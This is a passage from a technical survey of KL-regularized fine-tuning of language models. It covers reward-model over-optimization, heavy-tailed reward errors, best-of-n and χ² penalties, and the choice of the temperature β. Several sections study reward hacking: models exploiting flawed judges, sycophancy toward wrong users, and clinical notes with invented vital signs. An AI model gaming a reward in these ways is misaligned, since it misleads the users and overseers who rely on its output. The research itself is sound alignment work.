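At η = 1, the factor is 1.55 if one answer in 16 is correct and 0.66 if 15 are. The method therefore gives more weight to problems that the model seldom solves, but it never penalizes a correct answer or rewards a wrong one. The factor is also the derivative of exponential utility with respect to the success rate p. Training maximizes the average success rate when η is close to zero, and comes close to maximizing the average logarithm of the success rate when η is large. Risk-seeking thus produces the same kind of reweighting that Davis and Recht saw no general reason to prefer.

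Yu and colleagues trained diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked text over several steps rather than from left to right. They used a larger η while most of the text was still masked and reduced it as the text filled in. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 9.6% in a single attempt, compared with 3.9% after ordinary GRPO. On the 2025 problems, it solved 8.3%, compared with 2.4%. With 64 attempts per problem, the share solved at least once rose by about 10 percentage points over ordinary GRPO on the 2024 problems and 7 on the 2025 problems. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 1 to 2 points in a single attempt and 9 to 10 points with 64 attempts.

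The researchers chose their training checkpoints and values of η using results on these same benchmarks, so the gains may be somewhat inflated, though they chose checkpoints for ordinary GRPO in the same way. They repeated the evaluations with different random seeds but didn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

Risk-seeking amplifies errors in the check that assigns the rewards. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but the check wrongly accepts one in 16 of its answers. Every accepted answer is then wrong, and at η = 1 each receives the factor of 1.55 intended for rare correct solutions. With a learned reward model, the same exponential would add to the weight that overrated answers already gain from tilting.

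## Reward-model errors that the KL penalty does not contain

In the last section, the scoring errors on elaborate answers were normally distributed, so they were rarely very large. Reward models can also make rare but enormous errors, and developers rely on the KL penalty to keep these errors from doing damage. If the true reward meets a certain condition, a small KL divergence limits how much worse the average answer can get. But the penalty doesn't guarantee a small divergence, and even a model very close to its reference can get a huge score from a few worthless answers.

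### What a small divergence guarantees

Suppose the true reward of the reference model's answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A fine-tuned model at KL divergence K from the reference model can then raise or lower the average true reward by at most σ · √(2K), however bad the reward model is. At K = 0.02, the average can fall by at most 0.2σ. At K = 10, the limit is about 4.5σ, which is too loose to be useful.

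The limit fails if the true reward includes rare disasters. Suppose the reference model gives a catastrophic answer, with a true reward of −1,000, once in a million attempts. A fine-tuned model that gives this answer 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.08 from the reference model, but the answer lowers its average true reward by 10.

The KL penalty sets a price on divergence, so how far the model moves depends on the rewards. The tilted distribution exists only if its rescaling constant

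Z = E[exp(r/β)]

is finite, where the average is over the reference model's answers. Even a finite Z can come mostly from a few errors. If the other answers all score about 0, an answer with reference probability q outweighs them all once its score exceeds β · log(1/q). For a one-in-a-million answer at β = 0.1, a score of 1.4 is enough.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If the reward model's error has such a distribution, the average of exp(error/β) is infinite for every β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reference model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, such a model's average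 true reward is nearly the same as the reference model's.

Their proof constructs a policy that raises the probability of scores above some threshold t to c/t, for a constant c, and leaves relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged. Suppose a reward model's error is unrelated to true quality and exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. The table shows the results for c = 10. The last column gives the largest gain in proxy reward available at the same KL divergence if the proxy reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

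| Threshold t | Reference probability of a larger error | New probability | KL divergence | Gain in proxy reward | Largest gain, normal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1.06 | 14.8 | 1.45 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.020 | 15.0 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 15.0 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the model behaves differently from the reference once in 100,000 answers, but those answers score so highly that the average score rises by 15. A larger c would raise the average further, so the KL-regularized objective has no maximum at any β.

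The theorem shows that such models exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, and then the true reward might still improve. They are more worried about methods that adjust β to hold the KL divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments. A model trained this way can raise its score without moving further from the reference by making its errors more extreme instead of more frequent.

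The outcome is better if the errors have thin enough tails for Z to be finite and are independent of the true reward. Write the proxy reward as V + X, where V is the true reward and X the error. Then

exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β)

and tilting acts on V and X separately. At a given β, the average true reward is exactly what it would be with a perfect reward model. Errors only waste KL divergence. If V and X are both normal with variance 1, tilting at β = 0.5 raises the true reward by 2 at a KL divergence of 4, half of which comes from selecting for errors. A perfect reward model would achieve the same gain at a divergence of 2. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that V has no upper bound.

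The errors must be independent of true quality, not just average zero at every level of it. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward V is normal with variance 1, and the errors have variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 but are zero otherwise. At β = 0.5, tilting selects almost entirely from the noisy middle, and the average true reward is 0.49 instead of the 2 it would be without errors. This average never exceeds 1, however small β becomes. The elaborate answers also violated independence, because the reward model's scores were noisier for the worse class.

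Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. Its scores for 30,000 random token strings were ambiguous, but they are weak evidence about answers that a language model would write. The researchers also ran an automated search for high-scoring nonsense. A model that gave the best string from this search 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Its KL divergence would be 13.35, because the chat model gave that string almost no probability.

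This suggests that heavy tails weren't a problem for those two reward models, both from 2024 or earlier. But 16,000 samples are too few to reliably catch errors that occur once in a million answers, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. A model with a limited answer length has only finitely many possible answers, so its reward can't strictly be heavy-tailed. The theorem is still a good guide if the scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

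A bounded reward, such as a verifiable reward, rules out the heavy-tailed case, but bounding can introduce its own errors if the true stakes are unbounded. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose clipped reward would make it indifferent to the size of very large losses.

### Over-optimization curves

If light-tailed, independent errors are harmless, true quality should keep rising as optimization gets stronger. In experiments, it usually rises and then falls, which researchers call over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized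 language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are positive constants fitted to each setup. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks and then falls back to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak. In reinforcement learning, it takes about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores.

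Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, using one size of language model and one size of reward model. At a given KL divergence, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy score than runs without one, but no higher gold score. The penalty only made training settle earlier, so its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping the run early. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

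The result makes sense because the penalty pulls training toward the tilted distribution, which has the highest possible proxy reward at its KL divergence. But the model with the highest true reward at that divergence is tilted by the true reward, which nobody has. In Coste and colleagues' runs with a single reward model, the penalty that stopped the decline also lowered the final quality, which fits this account.

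Later work has confirmed the general shape of the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold scores. The KL divergence at which over-optimization begins is harder to predict. Gao and colleagues found that language models of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness, a 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimized severely at divergences where models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters did not immediately collapse. A KL limit that is safe for one model may therefore not be safe for another.

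How much optimization a reward model can support also depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answers as independent draws from a normal distribution of true rewards with standard deviation σ. They prove that, after M comparisons and at KL divergence K, no method can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

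where p is the share of answers that are relevant to any one prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further divergence can't raise this limit. The logarithm grows slowly. At p = 0.5, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 40%.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained 99.0%, so the experiments are stronger evidence that the peak grows slowly with M than that it follows the square root of log M. The results were similar with exact tilting, which they approximated by reweighting 8,192 answers to each prompt.

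Aouad and colleagues' theory explains diminishing returns but not the decline. The reward model in their proof is the best estimate that the comparisons allow, so its scores are right on average even for the answers that optimization selects, and extra divergence brings no benefit but does no harm. A decline therefore means that the reward model is worse than that best estimate. Their experiments reweighted existing answers and didn't train any language models on the proxies, so they don't test the finding about the KL penalty, which still seems to rest mainly on the 2022 experiment.

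### Best-of-n as approximate tilting

Best-of-n sampling optimizes against a reward model without any training. Its KL divergence from the reference model is

log n − (n − 1)/n

if no two answers have the same score. This gives 1.8 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence for the same amount of optimization, and for the same amount of over-optimization. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods. Plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

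Best-of-n and tilting both favor high scores while staying near the reference model, but they respond differently to extreme errors because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers. It can make an answer at most n times as probable as under the reference model. With n = 1,000, a one-in-a-million answer will come up at most 0.1% of the time, however large its lead in score. Tilting can multiply an answer's probability by as much as exp(R/β), where R is the range of the scores.

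This limits how often any single error appears, but best-of-n can still select mostly for errors. Kwa and colleagues analyze a close relative of best-of-n that keeps only answers above a score threshold. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have much heavier tails, the average true reward falls back to the reference model's as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent and their tails are light enough, the average true reward increases without limit.

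Soft best-of-n draws n answers from the reference model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(score/β). It approaches ordinary best-of-n as β shrinks and the reference model as β grows. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a bound on the method's performance and finds that an intermediate β is best when the reward model is imperfect.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose finding the best setting directly, which they call hedging. They give a theorem that, as n increases, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction once. They state it for any bounded true reward, but it also requires that true quality not rise and fall repeatedly as the score increases. Suppose an answer is good if its score ranks between the top 10% and the top 0.1%, or in the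 top 0.001%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 91% of the time at n = 100, about 10% of the time at n = 10,000, and almost always at n = 1,000,000. Real reward models are probably smoother than this, but a developer who sees quality fall can't use the theorem to rule out a later recovery.

The HedgeTune algorithm takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores and solves for the n or β at which the true reward stops improving. One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt, with the relation between proxy and true scores reversed for the top 5%. From about n = 50 onward, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature had a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. A second test followed Coste and colleagues' setup for training small proxies. Tuning found the peak in cases where quality rose and then fell, but when the proxy was misleading throughout,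 the best setting was to ignore it and use the reference model.

The method's main drawback is that it needs true scores, at least for a one-time calibration. It also finds only the best setting for a given reward model and doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which generates one answer plus a Poisson-distributed number of others and keeps the best. If the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the result is almost identical to a tilted distribution, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 higher at the same average score. Replacing each score with its percentile makes any scores uniform, but it also changes the target. Best-of-Poisson then approximates tilting by percentile, so an answer that scores far above all others counts as only slightly better than the runner-up.

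### A penalty that grows faster for rare answers

A developer can change the penalty instead of limiting n, so that training also cannot raise the probability of rare answers very far. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) do this in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* with the χ² divergence, which also appeared in the analysis of success conditioning.

Suppose a reward model has a mean squared error of ε² on the reference model's answers. Its average absolute error on a new model's answers is then at most

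√(C · ε²), where C = E[π(y)/π₀(y)] = 1 + χ²(π‖π₀)

and the expectation is over the new model's answers. C is called the coverage coefficient, since it is low when the reference model's answers cover what the new model writes. Take a reward model that is perfect except for one answer in a million, which it overrates by 100. Its mean squared error is 0.01. A model that gives this answer 10% of the time has a KL divergence of only 1.06, but its C is about 10,000. The formula then allows an average error of 10, which is exactly the error that occurs. The KL divergence gives no such warning, because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio.

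Huang and colleagues therefore maximize

E[r(y)] − β · [½ χ²(π‖π₀) + KL(π‖π₀)]

They keep the KL term for a technical reason. A pure χ² penalty can push an answer's probability to exactly zero, and then the algebra behind DPO no longer works. With both terms, the optimum satisfies

r(y) = β · [z + log z] + constant, where z = π(y)/π₀(y)

and the only difference from the KL version is the extra z. The corresponding loss is

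−log σ( β · [z₁ + log z₁] − β · [z₂ + log z₂] )

where z₁ and z₂ are the ratios for the preferred and rejected answers. The full method, χ² preference optimization, also clips the difference inside σ to a fixed range. If rewards range from 0 to R, the optimum can't make any answer more than 1 + R/β times as probable as before. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 for the KL penalty alone.

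One of their examples shows the difference this makes. Half of the time, the reference model gives an ordinary answer with a true reward of 0.5. Two rare answers, with probabilities of 0.005 each, have true rewards of 1 and 0. All other answers have a true reward of 0. Suppose there are 100 comparisons and none of them includes a rare answer, which happens about 13% of the time. The comparisons then give no evidence about which rare answer is better, and suppose the reward model rates the wrong one higher. The table shows the average true reward of the exact optimum. The reference model's average is 0.255.

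| β | KL penalty | χ² and KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.47 |

At β = 0.2, the KL penalty does slightly better than the mixed penalty, because it is weaker and 0.2 is large enough to keep the overrated answer rare. At lower values of β, the overrated answer dominates under the KL penalty. Under the mixed penalty, its probability is only 5% even at β = 0.05.

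The guarantee for χ² preference optimization compares the trained model with any other model π′. With n comparisons and a suitable β, the trained model's true reward falls short of that of π′ by an amount at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is the coverage coefficient of π′. The trained model is therefore not much worse than any model that the data cover well. In the example, a model that always gives the ordinary answer has a C of 2, so 100 comparisons are plenty. A model that always gives the good rare answer has a C of 200, and no method could reliably learn to do that from so little data. For ordinary DPO, comparable guarantees depend on the largest C of any model that training might produce, which is usually enormous.

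The guarantee assumes that labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the answers they compared were sampled from the reference model, and that the language model can represent the optimum. Its hidden constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best β depends on quantities the developer doesn't know. Huang and colleagues also prove that without the Bradley–Terry assumption, no method can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the desired model.

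The paper tests the method on summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model and describes the evaluation as preliminary. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summaries to a baseline's, averaged over three training runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χ² preference optimization | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
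| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the standard setup, with β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between the methods is within the noise. The new method degrades much less when the developer chooses β badly or trains for too long. Part of this advantage comes from comparing the methods at the same β, where the mixed penalty is stronger and keeps the model closer to the reference. The methods' best results are nearly the same, so the experiment shows that the new method is more robust but doesn't clearly show that it produces better summaries.

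### Choosing which answers to check

The χ² penalty keeps the model near answers for which the reward model has data. Developers can also collect data on the kinds of answers the model will give after training. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study a developer who has an automatic judge and can afford a few expert labels to correct it before training. Developers often ask experts to label typical answers from the current model. If the judge's errors are rare, those answers will seldom include one, and training will then lead the model to the errors that the experts missed.

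Their method, envelope sampling, starts from the model that would result from optimizing against the uncorrected judge. Let p be the probability that this model gives to some answer. If the judge has underrated the answer by s, a corrected judge would raise its probability to

p / (p + (1 − p) · exp(−s/β))

The method computes this for each answer, using the largest s that the developer considers plausible, and rescales the results to sum to one. The resulting distribution is the envelope, from which the developer draws answers for experts to label. It covers answers that the judge already favors and answers that might become common after a correction. In practice, the developer can sample from the judge-optimized model and randomly reject some answers, mostly the more probable ones. For long texts, every p is tiny, so unless s/β is very large, the formula multiplies them all by nearly the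 same factor, and the envelope is almost the same as the judge-optimized model.

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the shortfall in the KL-regularized objective, measured with the true reward, is at most

(1/(2β)) · coverage factor · variance of the corrected judge's error

where the variance is over the answers chosen for labeling. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an answer's probability under any model that training might plausibly produce and its probability of being chosen for labeling. The envelope makes the worst case of this factor as small as possible. The proof assumes that the true reward is within a known distance of the judge's scores, which developers usually can't verify, and that training reaches the exact tilted distribution.

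In a simplified case where k bad answers share a total probability of ε, finding them all takes on the order of k · log k labels on answers drawn from the envelope, and 1/ε times as many on answers drawn from the original model. An experiment tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. A model chose between the correct answer and the user's wrong answer to trivia questions, and a judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time originally and 37.7% of the time after tilting toward the judge's scores at β = 0.25. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the original model's answers left the error rate above 33%, while 256 labels on answers from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%. Labeling every answer at least once took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model, close to the predicted ratio. The researchers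 calculated the tilted distributions exactly, so the experiment tests the choice of which answers to label but does not involve fine-tuning.

In a second experiment, they did fine-tune models, to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded notes for completeness, including whether they reported vital signs such as blood pressure, and so overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labeled notes. When those eight came from the original model, 19.8% of the notes after training contained at least three invented vital signs, and quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When they came from the envelope, the share was 1.0%, slightly below the original model's 1.6%, and quality was 0.658. Labeling notes from the envelope prevented the damage, but training hardly improved the notes. The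 "expert" that labeled and graded the notes was also a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, so any errors it shares with the judge would not show up in these figures.

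## Sensitivity to the temperature

The choice of β can determine whether fine-tuning works. In Huang and colleagues' tests, one pass of DPO made summaries slightly better than the baseline at β = 0.05 and far worse at 0.005. The value is hard to choose because β sets the scale of the reward, how sharply the target favors the best answer, and (through the exponential average) how the objective treats risk, so changing β to adjust one of these also changes the others.

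### β depends on the scale of the reward

The tilted distribution depends on the reward r and the temperature β only through the ratio r/β, so a separate temperature adds no generality, as Levine remarks. A value of β is therefore meaningful only if the scale of the reward is also specified.

Published values of β are hard to reuse. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) found that human ratings of the fine-tuned model were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. Another developer can reuse those values only if the new reward model's scores are spread about as widely as the old one's.

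Normalizing the rewards, as Ziegler and colleagues did, helps only partly, because it fixes the variance over all prompts together and the spread can still differ from one prompt to the next. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 on one prompt and 1.5 on another, then at β = 0.5 the optimum has a KL divergence from the reference model of 0.18 on the first and 4.5 on the second.

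The scale of the penalty also depends on whether a program sums or averages over tokens. The KL divergence of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so averaging divides the penalty on a 1,000-token answer by 1,000, which has the same effect as dividing β by 1,000.

(Users of language models often set a different temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favors the most probable tokens. It takes no account of reward.)

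### Counting the same evidence many times

Rewards learned from comparisons have natural units. If 73% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley–Terry model sets A's reward 1 higher than B's. Suppose the reference model gives both answers the same probability. At β = 1, tilting produces odds of 2.7 to 1 in favor of A, so the fine-tuned model chooses A 73% of the time, matching the human preference rate. At β = 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1.

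In Bayes' rule, each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds. Since

exp(gap/β) = exp(gap)^(1/β)

a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 ten times, as though ten independent sources had each supplied the same evidence. Even tiny majorities grow this way. If 52% of people prefer A, the model gives A 69% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.97% of the time at β = 0.01.

Whether this is a fault depends on why people disagree. Suppose one answer really is better, and each labeler independently spots it 73% of the time. If 73 out of 100 labelers pick A, the odds that A is better are more than 10¹⁹ to 1, and a model that still gives B 27% of the time fails to reflect that evidence. The reward gap doesn't capture the strength of the evidence, because it depends on the share of labelers who picked each answer and not on how many labelers there were.

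Now suppose that tastes differ, and 27% of users prefer B. A model that always gives A satisfies 73% of users, while one that gives A 73% of the time satisfies only 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. So if the aim is to please as many users as possible, a small β is still better.

Matching the proportions makes more sense when the answers are supposed to represent a population. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, imagine a restaurant chain that is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, and needs to know whether its customers are split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. (A model could also just report the split.)

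### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which a fine-tuned model virtually disregards minority preferences. They trace it mainly to a lopsided reference model, which can cause it even at β = 1. For two answers,

target odds = reference odds · exp(gap/β)

Suppose 73% of people prefer B, but the reference model favors A by 99 to 1. At β = 1, the fine-tuned model gives A 97% of the time. At β = 0.1, it gives A less than 1% of the time. Matching the 27% of people who prefer A would require a β of about 0.18. If the reference model favored A and B equally, it would require a β of 1, so no single β can match people's preferences on every prompt.

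Their solution is to replace the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness and maximize

E[r(y) − log π(y)]

With this regularizer, the optimal policy is proportional to exp(r(y)) and does not depend on the reference model. It is provably the only regularizer that matches the preferences in the reward model, apart from variants that add terms with no effect on the optimum.

When this objective was used unmodified, the model produced gibberish. A model's perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it chooses among. For OPT-1.3B, a small language model, it was about 7 after standard RLHF and 2,344 after training with the new objective. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and without a reference model to rule them out, even a tiny probability on each adds up. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only to text whose probability under the reference model is above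 a threshold, and keep the KL penalty for everything else.

To test this version, they measured the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's preferences and the reward model's on pairs of answers. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The improvement is hard to interpret because the answers also became much longer. For Llama-2-7B, the average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens, apparently close to the maximum.

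Every extra token makes a text less probable, so a short answer is usually far more probable than a long one. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is one reason the reference model's preference within a pair was so often close to 0 or 1. If nearly all answers are the same length, this imbalance shrinks even if the model treats minority opinions no better. The probability of one exact text is also a poor measure of opinion, because there are thousands of ways to word the same view.

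### Choosing a success rate instead of β

Verifiable rewards are easier to handle because their scale is always 0 to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives an exact meaning for β in this case. Let p be the reference model's success rate on a prompt. Tilting multiplies the weight of every correct answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the other weights alone, so the target success rate μ satisfies

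μ/(1 − μ) = exp(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

The log-odds of success therefore rise by exactly 1/β. Solving for β gives

β = 1 / [log(μ/(1 − μ)) − log(p/(1 − p))]

Raising the probability from 5% to 90%, for example, means raising the log-odds from −2.94 to 2.20, which requires β = 1/5.14, or about 0.19. The table shows how much the required β depends on the initial probability.

| Reference success rate | β for a 90% target | KL divergence at that target | Target success rate at β = 0.2 |
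|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11 | 5.89 | 13% |
| 5% | 0.19 | 2.38 | 89% |
| 10% | 0.23 | 1.76 | 94% |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.37 | 99% |

Dymetman argues that the target success rate is a more meaningful setting than β, because it separates what the developer wants from how good the model already is. The developer can estimate the reference model's success rate p from a batch of its answers and then calculate β. For other bounded rewards, β still determines the target's average reward, but no simple formula relates the two.

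The calculation can go wrong if it uses an average success rate for prompts of different difficulty. Suppose the reference model succeeds 0.1% of the time on half of the prompts and 50% of the time on the other half. Its average is about 25%, and the formula then gives β = 0.30. The optimal policy at that β succeeds 3% of the time on the hard prompts and 96% on the easy ones, so its overall success rate is about 50% instead of the intended 90%. A separate β for each prompt would solve this, but estimating a success rate of 0.1% takes thousands of attempts.

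The formula also describes the exact optimum, but Dymetman warns that a real network may approach a high success rate by concentrating on a few correct answers, which is more a problem of diversity than of temperature.

### Letting a KL budget choose β

A developer can also decide how far the model may move and let β follow from that. Ziegler and colleagues did this with a simple feedback rule. After each batch, they calculated

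error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL

limited it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied β by 1 + 0.1 · error. The penalty grows when the model has drifted too far and shrinks when it has room to spare. Each update changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

A rule that adapts β during training can react too late. In an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), which used an adaptive β starting at 0.05, reward began to fall partway through training because the model had moved so far from the reference that the penalty outweighed the reward.

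The rule can also respond to noise. A KL divergence is never negative, but the usual estimate from a batch of answers can be. Maity (2026) points out in *SAFE* that an adaptive controller relaxes the penalty when the estimate is negative. In one failed run, the estimate rose from −0.09 to 2.89 within 150 steps, while the reward fell from 0.71 to 0.41. Maity's controller ignores negative estimates and adjusts its tolerance using the trend in reward and the randomness of the model's output. With more cautious value estimates, it achieved an average reward of 0.725, compared with 0.689 for ordinary PPO. A simpler controller with the same cautious estimates achieved only 0.672, so the details of the controller seem to matter. These results all come from one model with 3 billion parameters.

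Control researchers found a way to calculate the temperature directly. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018) alternates between computing an improved target distribution and fitting a neural network to it. Its successor, *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018), calls the temperature difficult to tune and instead sets a limit K on the KL divergence. For a single prompt, the right β is the one that minimizes

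β · K + β · log E[exp(r/β)]

where the average is over the reference model's answers. The second term is the familiar exponential average. The expression is convex in β, so a computer can find the minimum quickly.

In the three-answer example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a budget of 0.30 gives β = 1 and a budget of 1.06 gives β = 0.5. If all the rewards double, the budget of 0.30 gives β = 2 and the target stays the same. When rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a budget of K gives β = σ/√(2K), so β scales with the spread of the rewards.

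Tuning the temperature to enforce a KL limit seems to work well in control problems. *V-MPO* (2019) does this. *SPO* (2024) reports that a KL limit is less sensitive to the scale of the reward than a fixed temperature, and that one value of the limit worked in every environment tried.

These control methods, however, measure KL divergence from the policy before the latest update, while developers fine-tuning language models usually measure it from a fixed reference model. Ten successive updates at β = 1, each starting from the result of the last, produce the same tilted distribution as a single update of the original model at β = 0.1. A KL budget for each update therefore limits how fast the model changes but not how much it changes in total.

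A KL budget measured from a fixed reference model limits the total divergence, but the developer still has to choose the budget. The divergence at which over-optimization begins varies between models, and the heavy-tailed reward errors that Kwa and colleagues describe can do damage at almost any divergence.

Soft actor-critic, another control method, can adjust its temperature to keep the policy's entropy, or randomness, at a chosen level. This suits a robot that should keep trying varied movements, but it suits a language model less well, because an arithmetic question and a request for a poem need very different amounts of randomness. Entropy also doesn't distinguish varied good writing from varied nonsense, as the perplexity of 2,344 showed.

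### Changing β after training

Finding a good β by trial and error normally means training a new model for each value. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, avoid this by using a relation between the optima for different values of β. If π_β is the optimum at β, the optimum at β/λ is

π₀(y) · [π_β(y)/π₀(y)]^λ, rescaled to sum to one

In the three-answer example, squaring the ratios at β = 1 gives exactly the target for β = 0.5.

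Their method, DeRa, applies this formula one token at a time. It runs the reference model and the fine-tuned model side by side and combines their logits, the scores that each model converts into token probabilities:

λ · (fine-tuned logits) + (1 − λ) · (reference logits)

Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and larger values imitate training with a smaller β.

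The researchers tested DeRa on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a model at β = 0.1, used DeRa to imitate models trained at values from 0.2 down to 0.01, and also trained separate models at those values. Another language model, PaLM 2, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The imitations and the separately trained models performed similarly, and both showed that the original β was too large. Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, so a developer might use DeRa to find a good β and then train one final model at that value.

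DeRa is approximate because it works token by token. Suppose an answer can begin in two equally likely ways. The first opening always leads to a reward of 1. The second leads to a reward of 2 with probability 0.2 under the reference model, and otherwise to 0. Starting from the exact optimum at β = 1, DeRa with λ = 10 chooses the first opening 85% of the time. The exact optimum at β = 0.1 chooses the second more than 99.9% of the time, because the model can learn to continue it well. DeRa scores each opening by its average continuation at β = 1, so it underrates openings that lead to a high reward only with the right continuation.

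Large values of λ also magnify any flaws in the fine-tuned model. When Liu and colleagues asked a chat model how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at λ = 0 and refused at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still refused, but some of its words ran together. In a task of rewriting arguments in natural prose, the model invented less content at λ = 2, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments verbatim and added stray characters. These examples don't show whether a model trained at such a small β would have the same problems.

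### When the training code penalizes something else

A carefully chosen β can still have the wrong effect, because common training code doesn't follow the gradient of the stated objective. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, studied two standard ways to estimate KL divergence from sampled tokens. Let z be a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current model. The estimates are

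K1 = −log z

K3 = z − 1 − log z

The K1 and K3 estimators both give the correct KL divergence on average, and K3 usually varies less. Training programs either subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss. Updating the model changes both the estimate for each answer and how often the model gives that answer. Subtracting the estimate from the reward accounts only for the change in how often answers appear, while adding it to the loss accounts only for the change in the estimate.

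| Estimate | Where it goes | Gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

The penalty contributes only noise when K1 is in the loss, and it can push the model in the wrong direction when K3 is in the reward. For example, if the current model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the reference model gives it 0.5, K1 in the reward is −1.6, which acts as a bonus and makes the token more common. K3 is 2.4, a penalty that makes the token even rarer.

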